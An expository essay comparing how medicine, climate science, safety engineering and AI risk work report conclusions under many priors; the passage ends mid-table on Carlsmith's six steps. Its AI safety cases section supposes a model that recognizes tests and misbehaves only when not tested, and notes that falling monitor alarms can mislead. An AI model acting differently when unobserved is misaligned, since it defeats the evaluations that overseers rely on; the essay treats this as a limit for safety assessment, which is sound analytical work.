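Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that adding a numerical range to a figure reduced people's trust in it only slightly, while saying in words that the figure was uncertain reduced trust more. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020) reports their five experiments, which involved 5,780 people in total and used figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. One of the experiments ran on the BBC News website.

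This is encouraging for authors who give numbers, but such ranges are usually narrow and surround a best estimate. A range of posteriors from 0.5% to 83% has no best estimate, and readers could reasonably conclude that the author doesn't know the answer. The experiments don't show whether readers would trust the author less for admitting this.

Readers also have to judge how likely each value inside a range is. In *At Home on the Range?* (2015), Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues found that some people treat every value as equally likely, while others think the middle is more likely than the ends. People who are better with numbers more often favor the middle, and so do people who also receive a best estimate. In *Seeing What You Want to See*, Dieckmann and colleagues found that people's motives and worldviews affect which values they consider likely. This effect was weaker when the researchers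 made the correct interpretation clear.

Neither of the common readings is correct for a range of posteriors, because the set of priors has no weights. In the earlier example, the priors run from 0.1% to 50% and the likelihood ratio is 5. A reader who settles on the middle of the posteriors gets about 42%, while one who starts from the middle of the priors, 25%, gets 63%. Removing the 50% prior from the table lowers the middle of the posteriors to about 18%. The author can therefore change what these readers believe by choosing where the table ends. Readers with strong views may simply quote one end of the range, 0.5% if they think the danger is exaggerated or 83% if they want to stop AI development.

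Showing the priors next to the posteriors should make this harder, since readers can ask anyone who quotes 83% to defend a prior of 50%. But the experiments on ranges gave people an interval for a single quantity, so they don't test whether readers of a full table would look at the priors.

### From jurors to officials

Officials who read a technical report can take weeks over it, ask its authors questions and have a colleague redo the calculation, while a mock juror has only one sitting. Officials also have more choices than jurors, such as paying for further tests or regulating only the largest developers, so a modest change in probability could affect a policy even though it rarely changes a verdict.

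On the other hand, officials have departments to defend and often a position to justify, and a wide table gives them more numbers to choose from. They may also have read about a finding in the news long before the report arrives. A judge can try to keep evidence from the jury until an expert explains it. Nobody can do this for a widely reported test of an AI system, so officials will find it hard to say what their prior was before they heard the result.

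Their answers would also be harder to score. Geneticists can count how many people have a certain blood type, which gives the experimenter a defensible likelihood ratio to compare with the jurors' judgments. Most evidence about AI catastrophe has no such count behind it. If an official reads that a finding has a likelihood ratio of 5 but raises their estimate only from 10% to 15%, they may have misread the table, or they may think the ratio should be about 1.6.

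## Published practice in medicine and climate science

For decades, medical statisticians and climate scientists have published conclusions under several priors. Their readers also disagree about the prior, but can compare it with death counts or temperature records.

### Skeptical and enthusiastic priors

A doctor who has watched many promising cancer drugs fail will interpret a trial of a new one differently from the researcher who developed it. *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials* (Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar, 1994) proposed analyzing trials from both points of view, using two standard priors that should lie near the ends of the range of reasonable opinion.

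Both priors are based on $\delta$, the benefit the trial's designers hoped to detect. The skeptical prior is a normal distribution centered on no benefit, with a 5% chance that the true benefit exceeds $\delta$. The enthusiastic prior is a normal distribution centered on $\delta$, with a 5% chance that the new treatment is worse than the old one. Both have a standard deviation of $\delta/1.645$, so an analyst can construct them without interviewing anyone. If the trial has a 90% chance of detecting $\delta$ and a 5% false positive rate, using the skeptical prior is equivalent to adding data from an earlier trial a quarter of the size that found no difference.

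Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend that a committee considering stopping a trial early ask whether the results would convince someone whose prior favors the opposite conclusion. That person is a skeptic if the treatment seems to work and an enthusiast if it seems useless.

One example is a trial of the drugs levamisole and fluorouracil in patients who had had surgery for bowel cancer. After 192 deaths, the death rate without the drugs was about 1.49 times the rate with them. The designers had hoped to detect a ratio of 1.35. Other statisticians had suggested that a ratio of at least 1.33 would justify the drugs' toxicity, inconvenience and expense.

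The calculation uses logarithms of these ratios. The observed ratio becomes 0.40, the skeptic's prior mean is 0 and the enthusiast's is 0.30. Each prior carries as much weight as 120 deaths, so the skeptic's posterior mean is

$$\frac{120 \times 0 + 192 \times 0.40}{120 + 192} \approx 0.25$$

which is a ratio of 1.28.

| Prior | Estimated ratio of death rates | Probability of any benefit | Probability of enough benefit to justify the drugs |
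|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (the data alone) | 1.49 | 99.7% | 78% |
| Skeptical | 1.28 | 98.5% | 35% |
| Enthusiastic | 1.44 | 99.9% | 74% |

The conclusion that the drugs reduce deaths is robust, but the conclusion that they reduce deaths enough to be worth taking is not. Spiegelhalter and colleagues suggest that the trial might have continued for this reason, and point out that European doctors had not adopted the treatment and were still running trials of it. When they added an earlier study with a weaker result, the skeptic's probability of some benefit rose to 99.3%, but the probability of a worthwhile benefit fell to 22%.

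In another trial both priors led to the same decision. Misonidazole was supposed to make radiotherapy more effective, but it caused serious nerve damage. By September 1981 an enthusiast would have put the probability of a benefit large enough to justify that risk at only 1.6%, and a skeptic would have put it at 0.1%. Britain's Medical Research Council stopped the trial, though it didn't use Bayesian methods to decide.

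These analyses were retrospective, so the priors didn't influence what happened. In new trials, the standard skeptical prior can be too weak, because designers sometimes choose an unrealistically large $\delta$ so that they can run a smaller trial. A larger $\delta$ makes the prior wider, so less evidence is needed to overcome it. *Bayesian methods in HTA*, a review for British health technology assessment, recommends examining a range of priors and stating the evidence behind each one. That evidence gives readers a better chance of noticing when a skeptical prior is too weak.

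### The FDA's draft guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs. Its draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), gives nonbinding recommendations to companies whose main evidence comes from a Bayesian analysis. The FDA issued the draft in January and accepted comments until March 13, according to BioPharm International (2026). In October, software documentation based on the guidance still described it as a draft.

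The prior matters to regulators because a company can use it to include results from other studies. In 2022, for example, the FDA approved Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, after an analysis that combined the final trial with data from an earlier one. But if a company tests a drug in children and uses all the adult results as its prior, the adult data alone may meet the usual standard for success, regardless of the results in children. The FDA therefore expects companies to discount the data they borrow.

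Before the trial, a company should specify and justify its prior, and list the sources it used and those it left out. It should also report the prior's effective sample size, which is the number of patients whose data would carry as much information as the prior. This is the same idea as the strength $s$ in Walley's beta model. The company should plan further analyses with other reasonable priors and define success, usually as a minimum probability that the benefit exceeds some threshold. After the trial, its report to the FDA should give the results under the alternative priors, including priors that borrow more or less information.

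Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, stresses that the FDA permits Bayesian methods but also expects companies to justify their priors and success criteria. The FDA's draft guidance sets no limit on how much a result may change between priors, and the company and the FDA must agree on which priors are reasonable. The FDA also acknowledges that skeptical priors "have not been standard practice in drug development", more than thirty years after Spiegelhalter and colleagues proposed them. It suggests considering them when several closely related drugs have failed.

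### The bayprior software

*bayprior* (Penn, 2026) describes free software that automates much of this work. Users enter experts' estimates, and the program converts them into priors, pools them, and checks whether the trial data conflict with the pooled prior. It then recalculates the posterior for each prior in a grid of alternatives and puts the results in a report with a checklist based on the FDA's draft.

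Penn demonstrates the method on an invented cancer trial in which the drug has to beat a response rate of 30%. One expert expects a rate of 30% and another expects 42%, so the pooled prior has a mean of 36%. At the interim analysis, 18 of 40 patients have responded. Across the grid of priors, the posterior mean ranges from 33% to 52%, and the probability that the true rate is above 30% ranges from 71% to about 100%. Penn finds that no prior in the grid reverses the trial's qualitative conclusion.

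That is true of the posterior mean, which is always above 30%. But the example doesn't include the probability of success needed for the trial to count as positive. If the company required 95%, the trial would be positive under only some of the priors in the grid.

The skeptical prior would probably fail too. Penn reports that this prior conflicts mildly with the data but doesn't give its posterior. Penn's figures imply that the prior has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, which gives a probability of about 83% that the drug beats the target, compared with about 97% under the pooled prior. Part of the difference arises because Penn centers the skeptical prior on a response rate of 20%, well below the trial's benchmark of 30%. Researchers can therefore report every analysis on the checklist and still call a result robust when it depends on the prior.

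Penn warns that the software's five measures of conflict between the prior and the data are not five independent pieces of evidence, because all five depend on the distance between the two relative to their spreads.

### Flat priors for climate sensitivity

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is how much the Earth would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. A 1979 report put it between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave the same range in 2013.

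Part of the difficulty was choosing a prior. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 extra watts per square meter, and the planet warms until it radiates that much more heat into space. If it radiates $\lambda$ more watts per square meter for each degree of warming, the sensitivity is

$$S = \frac{4}{\lambda}$$

A researcher who wants to assume as little as possible might give equal probability to every value of the climate sensitivity $S$ between 1°C and 20°C. Another might do the same for the feedback parameter $\lambda$ over the matching range, from 0.2 to 4 (climate scientists usually write $\lambda$ with a minus sign). The first prior gives an 82% probability to a sensitivity above 4.5°C and the second gives 18%, though both seem neutral. All the sensitivities from 10°C to 20°C correspond to values of $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 0.4, so a flat prior on $\lambda$ gives them very little probability.

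Only strong evidence removes the difference. Suppose a study estimates $\lambda$ at 1.3 with a standard deviation of 0.44. The probability of a sensitivity above 4.5°C is about 17% with the flat prior on $\lambda$ and about 52% with the flat prior on $S$.

In 2005 David Frame and colleagues pointed out that estimates of climate sensitivity depend on the prior. In 2011 James Annan and Julia Hargreaves argued that researchers should stop using flat priors on sensitivity, because these make extreme warming probable before anyone has looked at the evidence. Many of the alarming upper limits in earlier studies came partly from flat priors.

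### The 2020 assessment

Annan and Hargreaves later joined a team of 25 scientists who assessed all the evidence together. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, used three kinds:

- how clouds, water vapor, ice and other parts of the climate respond to warming
- how much the Earth has warmed since industrialization
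- how temperatures changed in the distant past, especially in the last ice age and a warm period about three million years ago

All three kinds of evidence are hard to reconcile with a sensitivity below 2°C. The ice age provides the strongest evidence against values above 4.5°C, because a very sensitive planet should have cooled more than Earth did.

The team's baseline prior was flat for each of six feedbacks that add up to $\lambda$. They also tried a prior that was flat in sensitivity itself up to 20°C. Holding that second prior means expecting in advance that the six feedbacks happen to sum to nearly zero. Breaking the quantity into physical parts let the team criticize a prior that looked harmless when they considered only the total.

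| Estimate | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | |
| Sherwood and colleagues, baseline | 2.6 to 3.9°C | 2.3 to 4.7°C |
| Sherwood and colleagues, robust | 2.3 to 4.5°C | 2.0 to 5.7°C |

For the robust range, the team repeated the calculation with different priors and with allowances for errors that are hard to quantify. They then chose limits wide enough to contain the results of all the tests they considered plausible, so the robust "66% range" is not the 66% range from any one analysis. In an article for Carbon Brief, the team plotted the baseline and robust ranges next to the IPCC's earlier one, so readers could see how much the extra caution widened the range.

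Even the robust range depends on judgments about the evidence. A simplified calculation that leaves out evidence from the distant past gives a 90% range of 2.2 to 6.9°C, with an upper end well above the robust limit of 5.7°C. A reader who distrusts reconstructions of ancient temperatures therefore can't treat 5.7°C as a safe upper bound.

The baseline calculation also treats the three kinds of evidence as independent, but the team was concerned about one error that two of them might share. Warm parts of the tropical oceans have been warming faster, relative to cooler parts, than climate models predict. If this is a lasting response to carbon dioxide, the historical evidence and the evidence about feedbacks would both make the sensitivity look too high. Allowing for this shared error widened the range only slightly, from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C, because most of the uncertainty in each kind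 of evidence has other causes.

Sherwood and colleagues were less systematic about errors that would push one estimate up and another down. They ignored the connection such errors create between estimates, on the grounds that this could only make their range too wide. They also admit that they can't rule out major dependencies that nobody has thought of.

### The IPCC and later criticism

The assessment strongly influenced the IPCC's next report, in 2021, which raised the lower end of the likely range from 1.5°C to 2.5°C and reduced the upper end to 4°C. The IPCC judged the evidence itself, and its range is closer to the team's baseline range than to their robust range.

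The independent researcher Nic Lewis later redid the analysis with the same equations. He objected to letting investigators choose the prior, because the resulting ranges may not contain the true value as often as they should. He instead computed a prior from a mathematical rule, revised some of the data, and got much lower estimates. Skeptical Science's *Climate Sensitivity*, a reposted blog reply to Lewis, calls the original results quite reasonable. Because Lewis changed both the prior and the data, the gap between the final estimates doesn't measure the effect of the prior alone. To see that effect, readers would need results with each change made separately.

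### What AI catastrophe lacks

Researchers in both fields can base their likelihoods on data rather than opinion. In a randomized trial, the number of deaths in each group determines the likelihood once everyone accepts a standard statistical model. Climate scientists disagree more about their models, but they can test them against satellite and ice-core data. For AI catastrophe, the likelihoods are usually judgments, like the prior, so a table that varies only the prior covers less of the uncertainty than it would in a drug trial.

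Medicine also has repeated cases, so statisticians can work out how skeptical a prior must be to keep false positives rare across many trials. For a trial with five planned analyses, Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that a skeptical prior with as much weight as 27% of the planned sample keeps the false positive rate at 5%. Climate scientists have only one planet, but they can estimate its climate sensitivity from several episodes, each with different sources of error. Nobody can calibrate a prior for human extinction in either of these ways.

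Opinions in medicine can be far apart too. When researchers asked nine clinicians about a new form of radiotherapy, two gave ranges that didn't overlap. But the standard priors are close enough for a trial to bring them together. In the bowel cancer example, the skeptic began with a 5.6% probability of a worthwhile benefit and the enthusiast with 52%, so their odds differed by a factor of about 18. With priors of 0.1% and 50% on AI catastrophe, the odds differ by a factor of 999.

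It is easier to agree on the outcome. Sherwood and colleagues found that some estimates of climate sensitivity seemed to conflict only because their definitions were different or vague, so they chose one definition and converted all the evidence to it. Researchers writing about AI catastrophe could do the same.

People assessing AI risk could also fix their priors and decision rules before seeing any results. Before a British trial of neutron therapy for pelvic cancer had disclosed any results, researchers interviewed ten clinicians and physicists about what they expected. On average, they gave a 26% probability that neutron therapy was enough of an improvement to become routine treatment. After 59 deaths, that probability fell to 0.4%. Because the earlier estimates were on record, nobody could claim to have expected this all along. A company about to test an AI system could likewise publish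 its set of priors, the likelihood of each possible result and the threshold for delaying release. Critics might still reject the likelihoods, but the company couldn't change them or drop an inconvenient prior after seeing the result.

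## Safety assurance: worst-case priors for systems that rarely fail

Safety engineers often have to judge a system that has never failed. For example, the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor may handle thousands of simulated emergencies correctly, and an assessor must then say how confident to be that its probability of failure is below a target. A record without failures is weak evidence about very small probabilities, so the answer depends heavily on the prior.

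A standard Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution for the failure probability. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, object that engineers who choose a distribution for convenience add assumptions they can't justify. Engineers can more easily defend a single statement based on experience with similar projects, such as 80% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, needs only a few such statements and gives the worst posterior consistent with them.

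### The worst prior for a clean record

Suppose a system has an unknown failure probability $x$ on each run, and the runs are independent. The likelihood of $n$ runs without a failure is then $(1-x)^n$. Before testing, the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that $x$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the engineers' target. (Here $\varepsilon$ is a failure probability, not the contamination fraction it denoted earlier.) After testing, the assessor wants to claim that $x$ is at most $p$, a looser limit.

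Let $A$ be the part of the average likelihood that comes from values of $x$ up to $p$, and $B$ the part that comes from values above $p$. The posterior confidence in the claim is $A/(A+B)$, so the worst prior makes $A$ small and $B$ large. It has two parts:

- The probability $\theta$ has to go somewhere between 0 and $\varepsilon$. A clean record is least likely at $\varepsilon$, so all of it goes there.
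- The remaining $1-\theta$ has to go above $\varepsilon$. Anything between $\varepsilon$ and $p$ would support the claim, so it goes above $p$. A clean record is most likely at the lowest value available, so all of it goes just above $p$.

This gives

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

The prior odds are $\theta/(1-\theta)$, and each clean run multiplies them by the likelihood ratio $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-p)$. With $\theta = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $p = 0.001$, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.0009. A thousand clean runs multiply the odds by about 2.5, from 9:1 to 22:1 (95.7% confidence). The table also shows two stricter claims.

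| Clean runs | Claim: at most 0.001 | At most 0.0002 | At most 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 90.9% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | 93.7% | 90% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 96.1% | 90% |

In the last column $p$ equals $\varepsilon$, and no amount of failure-free operation raises the worst-case confidence above $\theta$. The worst prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at $\varepsilon$ and 10% just above it, and a clean record is almost equally likely in both cases. For a claim stricter than $\varepsilon$, the worst-case confidence is zero, because all of $\theta$ could lie on values that meet the engineers' target but not the claim.

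Readers who dispute the 90% can calculate the smallest $\theta$ that would give 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.001. That minimum is 88.5% after 1,000 clean runs and 17% after 5,000.

### Autonomous vehicles

Zhao and colleagues applied this to self-driving cars and extended the work in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* (2020). American drivers had 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. The researchers imagine a company that aims to make its cars 100 times safer than that, and ask how far the cars must drive without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

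| Method | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| Conservative, 90% prior confidence in the company's goal | 69 million |
| Classical statistics, from an earlier RAND Corporation study | 275 million |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 275 million |
| Conservative, 10% prior confidence in the company's goal | 476 million |

The classical figure means that cars more dangerous than human drivers would have at most a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Unlike the other figures, it isn't based on a probability that the cars are safe. The uniform prior happens to give the same mileage to within a mile.

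The conservative method can therefore require less testing than the ordinary ones. Its formula gives the same mileage as the classical method when $\theta$ is about 49%, so the reduction depends on whether the company can justify a higher $\theta$. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing $\theta$ on a simple backup system that stops the car safely without machine learning, since engineers can verify such a system by established methods. Their starting estimate would be the share of similarly verified systems that later turned out to be free of safety faults. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, replies that the safety monitors in current vehicles are also far from perfect.

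If the car kills someone after 69 million clean miles, the conservative answer gets much worse. For records with failures, Zhao and colleagues add a lower limit on the fatality rate. They set it at one per quadrillion miles because a tire or engine can fail on any car. The worst prior now puts the 90% at this limit, where a death is almost impossible, and the other 10% just above the human rate. Their formula implies that the company would need about 1.5 billion more clean miles to return to 95%.

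With 43 deaths and a target 20% better than human drivers, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles of driving, while the uniform prior requires 6.4 billion. Raising the conservative method's lower limit on the death rate to one death per trillion miles reduces its requirement to about 45 billion. If the limit were zero, no amount of driving could restore any confidence after a single death.

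### A new city or a new version

Companies update their cars and move them to new places, so Zhao and colleagues also ask how much an old safety record should count after such a change. The assessor states a confidence $\varphi$ that the car is no more dangerous after the change than before. If $\varphi$ is 100%, every old mile counts as a new one, so after 69 million clean miles with the old version, the new one needs no testing.

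The new version needs 19 million clean miles of its own if $\varphi$ is 99% and 170 million if $\varphi$ is 80%. The second figure is more than the 69 million that the old version needed when it had no driving record. This is because the assessor had 90% confidence in the old version's design but has only a comparison to go on for the new one. In the worst case, there is a 20% chance that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one just misses the target. Clean miles with the old version can't count against that possibility, and beyond a certain point they make it more likely, so the new version then needs more testing as the old one's record improves.

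Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, also give the new conditions a separate prior. In their example, a car moves from winter to summer driving, which reduces the share of dangerous situations from 14% to 9%. They find that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. The car itself stays the same, and they leave software updates to future work.

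### Doubts about independent runs

All these calculations multiply the odds by the same factor for every clean run, which is correct only if the runs are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt independence and allow that a failure may make another failure more likely on the next run. At the extreme, a system either passes every test or fails every test, so a system with a failure probability of one in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of a clean record, however long the testing lasts.

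They gave a 5% probability to clustering of this kind and took their target from a British nuclear plant. As clean tests accumulated, worst-case confidence rose to a peak and then fell towards zero. They proved that this fall eventually happens whenever the assessor gives clustering any probability at all.

A simplified version of the earlier example shows why. In this version, half of the 10% of the prior just above $p = 0.001$ belongs to a system whose runs all succeed or all fail together.

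| Clean runs | Confidence if all runs are independent | Confidence with 5% on clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 92.3% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | 91.6% |
| 20,000 | over 99.99% | 71% |
| 50,000 | over 99.99% | 11% |

A good system that fails once in 10,000 independent runs has less than a 1% chance of completing 50,000 runs without a failure. The clustered system has a 99.9% chance, so a very long clean record is evidence that the system is the clustered one.

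The collapse in confidence depends on assuming that even a good system sometimes fails. If the assessor assigned half of the 90% to the possibility that the system never fails, confidence would stay between 90% and 94% however long the testing lasted. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results consistent with this. The assessor would still never reach the 95% confidence that seemed justified after 1,000 runs without failure when independence was certain.

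A bad system might have a long clean record because the tests are easier than real use, or because the people checking the results miss failures. More tests of the same kind won't reveal either problem.

### Roads that differ

Popov, a colleague of Salako's at City St George's, University of London, objects to treating all miles alike. Popov's invented example has five driving conditions with different accident rates. The assessor expects cars to spend 10% of their miles in the most dangerous condition. A fleet then drives 500 miles without an accident, about a quarter of them in that condition.

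After this record, a model with one accident rate for all roads gives a lower estimate of the cars' accident risk, while Popov's model, which keeps the conditions separate, gives a higher one. In Popov's model, the expected probability of an accident per mile rises from about 0.229% to 0.245%. The clean miles lower the estimated risk in every condition, but the assessor also learns that the cars spend more time in the worst condition than expected.

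That second inference is questionable, because a company may deliberately test on difficult roads. If the assessor kept the original mix of conditions, the expected probability would fall to about 0.195%. Popov's pessimistic result therefore comes from the assumption that future driving will resemble the testing.

Popov then compares this model with conservative Bayesian inference. For the claim that the accident probability is at most 0.1% per mile, conservative inference gives 2.83% confidence and the detailed model gives 2.3%, so the supposed worst case is the more optimistic of the two. For a limit of 0.3%, Popov reports a larger gap, 92.6% against 76.3%, but the 92.6% is wrong because the calculation uses the 82% prior confidence in the 0.3% limit as if it were confidence in the much stricter 0.1% limit. Correcting this lowers the conservative figure to 82%. That is still higher than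 76.3%, so the objection holds, though the gap is smaller.

### Conservatism and robustness

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, accept that the result can be too optimistic in cases like Popov's. They reply that the method finds the worst posterior only for the given evidence and statistical model. An assessor who leaves the road conditions out of both has no guarantee about a model that includes them.

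Salako and Muhammad found a similar problem in failure records. Software that decides when a car should brake can raise a false alarm or miss a danger, but a company may record only that it failed. In one example, the software makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. An assessor who knows which kind of error it was needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who knows only the total. The better-informed assessor needs more because they have to consider that good software might almost never make that kind of error. When the record doesn't show the types, they recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of error types and reporting the lowest.

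Which prior is worst also depends on the claim. In the running example, after 100 clean runs, the prior that gives the lowest confidence in the 0.001 limit yields an expected failure probability of 0.018%. Moving the doubtful 10% of the prior to a failure probability of about 1% raises the expected value to 0.049%. An assessor who reuses the first prior because it is "the conservative one" would understate the worst expected failure probability by almost two-thirds. Zhao and colleagues warn against this mistake.

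A worst case is also only one end of the range that a robust Bayesian analysis gives. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain that a conservative assessor calculates only the bad end and asks whether it is acceptable, without measuring how much the prior matters. This suits someone who has to approve or reject a system and follows the worst-case rule described earlier. However, a worst-case confidence of 60% doesn't show whether other reasonable priors would give 65% or 99%.

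Their paper also shows that an ordinary prior can greatly reduce the amount of testing required without anyone noticing. With a uniform prior, 4,602 clean tests are enough for 99% confidence that software will handle its next 46 tasks correctly. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure probability, and let its shape within each range vary. In the worst case, the same confidence required 46,861 clean tests. The uniform shape within each range, which nobody had argued for, had lowered the requirement by more than 42,000 tests.

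### AI safety cases

Some AI researchers want developers to write safety cases, which began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) stresses that engineers maintain it from the start of development until they retire the system. Its claims are usually yes-or-no statements, such as "releasing this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk." *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that decision-makers still need to know how likely such a claim is to be true.

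Conservative Bayesian inference could supply that probability when the evidence is a long series of similar tests. A developer would have to state $\theta$, $\varepsilon$ and the claimed limit, and a regulator could check the arithmetic and calculate the break-even $\theta$. Defending $\theta$ would be the hard part. Engineers can sometimes base it on how earlier systems verified in the same way turned out, but advanced AI models have no comparable history.

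Frequent changes to the models make this harder. Salako and Muhammad say their results apply only between significant software updates. To reuse an old model's record, a developer would need high confidence that the new model is no more dangerous, which is hard to defend when the new model can do more. A good trend across versions isn't enough, as Zhao and colleagues argue about the falling rate at which human drivers have to take over from self-driving cars. The latest update may have made the car worse, and nobody will know until it fails. Drivers may also intervene less because they trust the car more. A fall in the number of alarms raised by people who monitor AI models could mislead in the same way.

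A developer also has to decide what the tests represent. Many evaluations check whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task, so failure is the reassuring result. Testers often divide the task into stages and start the agent at each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) use classical statistics to calculate what a record of such failures can support. In their example, an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four stages, and the developer wants 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. The record supports this claim for up to 169 attempts in real use if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

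Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed in real use than in the tests, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues emphasize that the tests don't check this assumption. It isn't enough for the assumption to hold on average. Suppose a hidden circumstance, present in 10% of real uses, makes the agent succeed at every stage, and the agent otherwise always fails. Its chance of passing two stages is then 10%, rather than the 1% that independent stages would give.

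A model that recognizes tests could break the assumption completely. Suppose an assessor gives a 90% probability to a model that never misbehaves and 5% to one that misbehaves only when it isn't in a test. The other 5% goes to an ordinary unsafe model, which enough testing will expose. Both of the first two models pass every test, so the assessor's confidence that the model is safe can never exceed

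$$\frac{0.90}{0.90 + 0.05} \approx 94.7\%$$

To raise this limit, the developer would need evidence about the 5% itself, such as results from tests that the model can't tell apart from real use.

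## AI risk models: what their sensitivity tables vary

Most published models of AI risk come with some kind of sensitivity table, but few of those tables update a prior on evidence. More often the author guesses every input, varies the guesses and reports how the answer changes. This can show which guess matters most. It can't show how far a finding should change a reader's mind, because there is no finding in the calculation. (The Digital Consciousness Model, which does update several priors on the same evidence, is about whether AI systems are conscious, not whether they are dangerous.)

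### Sixty-four years without AGI

Tom Davidson's 2021 report on "semi-informative priors" is a clear example of updating. Davidson asked when someone should expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can, if they knew little more than when people started trying to build it and how long they had failed.

The simplest version treats every year since 1956, when the field of AI began, as one trial with the same unknown chance of success. The user chooses a first-trial probability of $1/N$, the chance they would have given to success in the first year. The prior is a beta distribution with mean $1/N$ and, in the terms of Walley's model, a strength of $N$ years. After $n$ failed years, the chance of success in the next year is $1/(N+n)$. The chance that the next $m$ years all fail is a product in which nearly everything cancels:

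$$\frac{N+n-1}{N+n} \times \frac{N+n}{N+n+1} \times \cdots \times \frac{N+n+m-2}{N+n+m-1} = \frac{N+n-1}{N+n+m-1}$$

The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$\frac{m}{N+n+m-1}$$

By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, and 16 years remained until the end of 2036. The middle column below sets $n$ to zero, so it gives the chance of success in 16 years for someone who hasn't counted the failures.

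| First-trial probability | Chance in 16 years, ignoring the failures | Chance by 2036, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 1 in 300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 13.9% | 8.9% |

The evidence reduces the ratio of the highest answer to the lowest from about nine to six. It hardly affects the first row, because someone who expected to wait a thousand years learns little from 64 years of failure.

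The three rows share a starting date, a definition of a trial and a constant chance of success. The starting date matters only for optimistic priors. Counting from 2000 raises the estimate in the bottom row from 8.9% to 11.9% and leaves the one in the top row at about 1.5%. Assuming a constant chance has the same weakness as assuming a constant risk in Walley's model, because a year of research on 1960s computers counts as much as a recent year. Every year without AGI also lowers the estimate, even a year of very rapid progress.

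### Priors from past events

For the risk of extinction, Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a rough exercise from 2023, looked for priors in reference classes. A reference class is a set of past events that resemble the one in question, such as earlier inventions that people feared. Here are four of the classes, with estimates for a period of fifty years:

| Reference class | Lowest to highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
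|---|---|---|---|
| Species that die out when a much more intelligent one appears | 0% to 67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from a threatening invention | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Products with a serious defect | about 0% to 59% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Known extinction risks, such as asteroids | 0% to 0.06% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

The two means can differ by a factor of more than ten even when they use the same kind of data. A geometric mean multiplies $n$ numbers and takes the $n$th root, so very small numbers pull it down much further than they pull down an arithmetic mean. Freitas-Groff weights the estimates by judgment and replaces zeros with the next lowest value. The prior for AI causing human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how someone interprets and combines the classes.

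Only the second row includes an update. Freitas-Groff starts with a beta prior that has a mean of 50% and the weight of one observation, then updates it on inventions that seemed threatening but didn't wipe people out. After $n$ of them, the estimate is $0.5/(n+1)$. The estimates of 0.6% and 6.3% correspond to about 81 inventions and about 7, so most of the difference comes from how finely someone divides up the history of technology. Choosing a uniform prior instead would roughly double both estimates, to 1.2% and 11%. The prior matters, as Freitas-Groff warns, because nobody has ever observed a human extinction, but it affects the estimate less than how the inventions are counted.

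Freitas-Groff offers the whole range as a starting point and encourages readers to adjust it for other arguments. The table helps with this, even though most of it has no posteriors, because it shows that a high prior depends on the comparison with animals that humans drove to extinction. Critics can then explain why AI's relationship to people is unlike people's relationship to mammoths.

### Carlsmith's six steps

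In a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, Joseph Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and act strategically | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building a safe version is much harder than building an unsafe one that still looks attractive | 40% |
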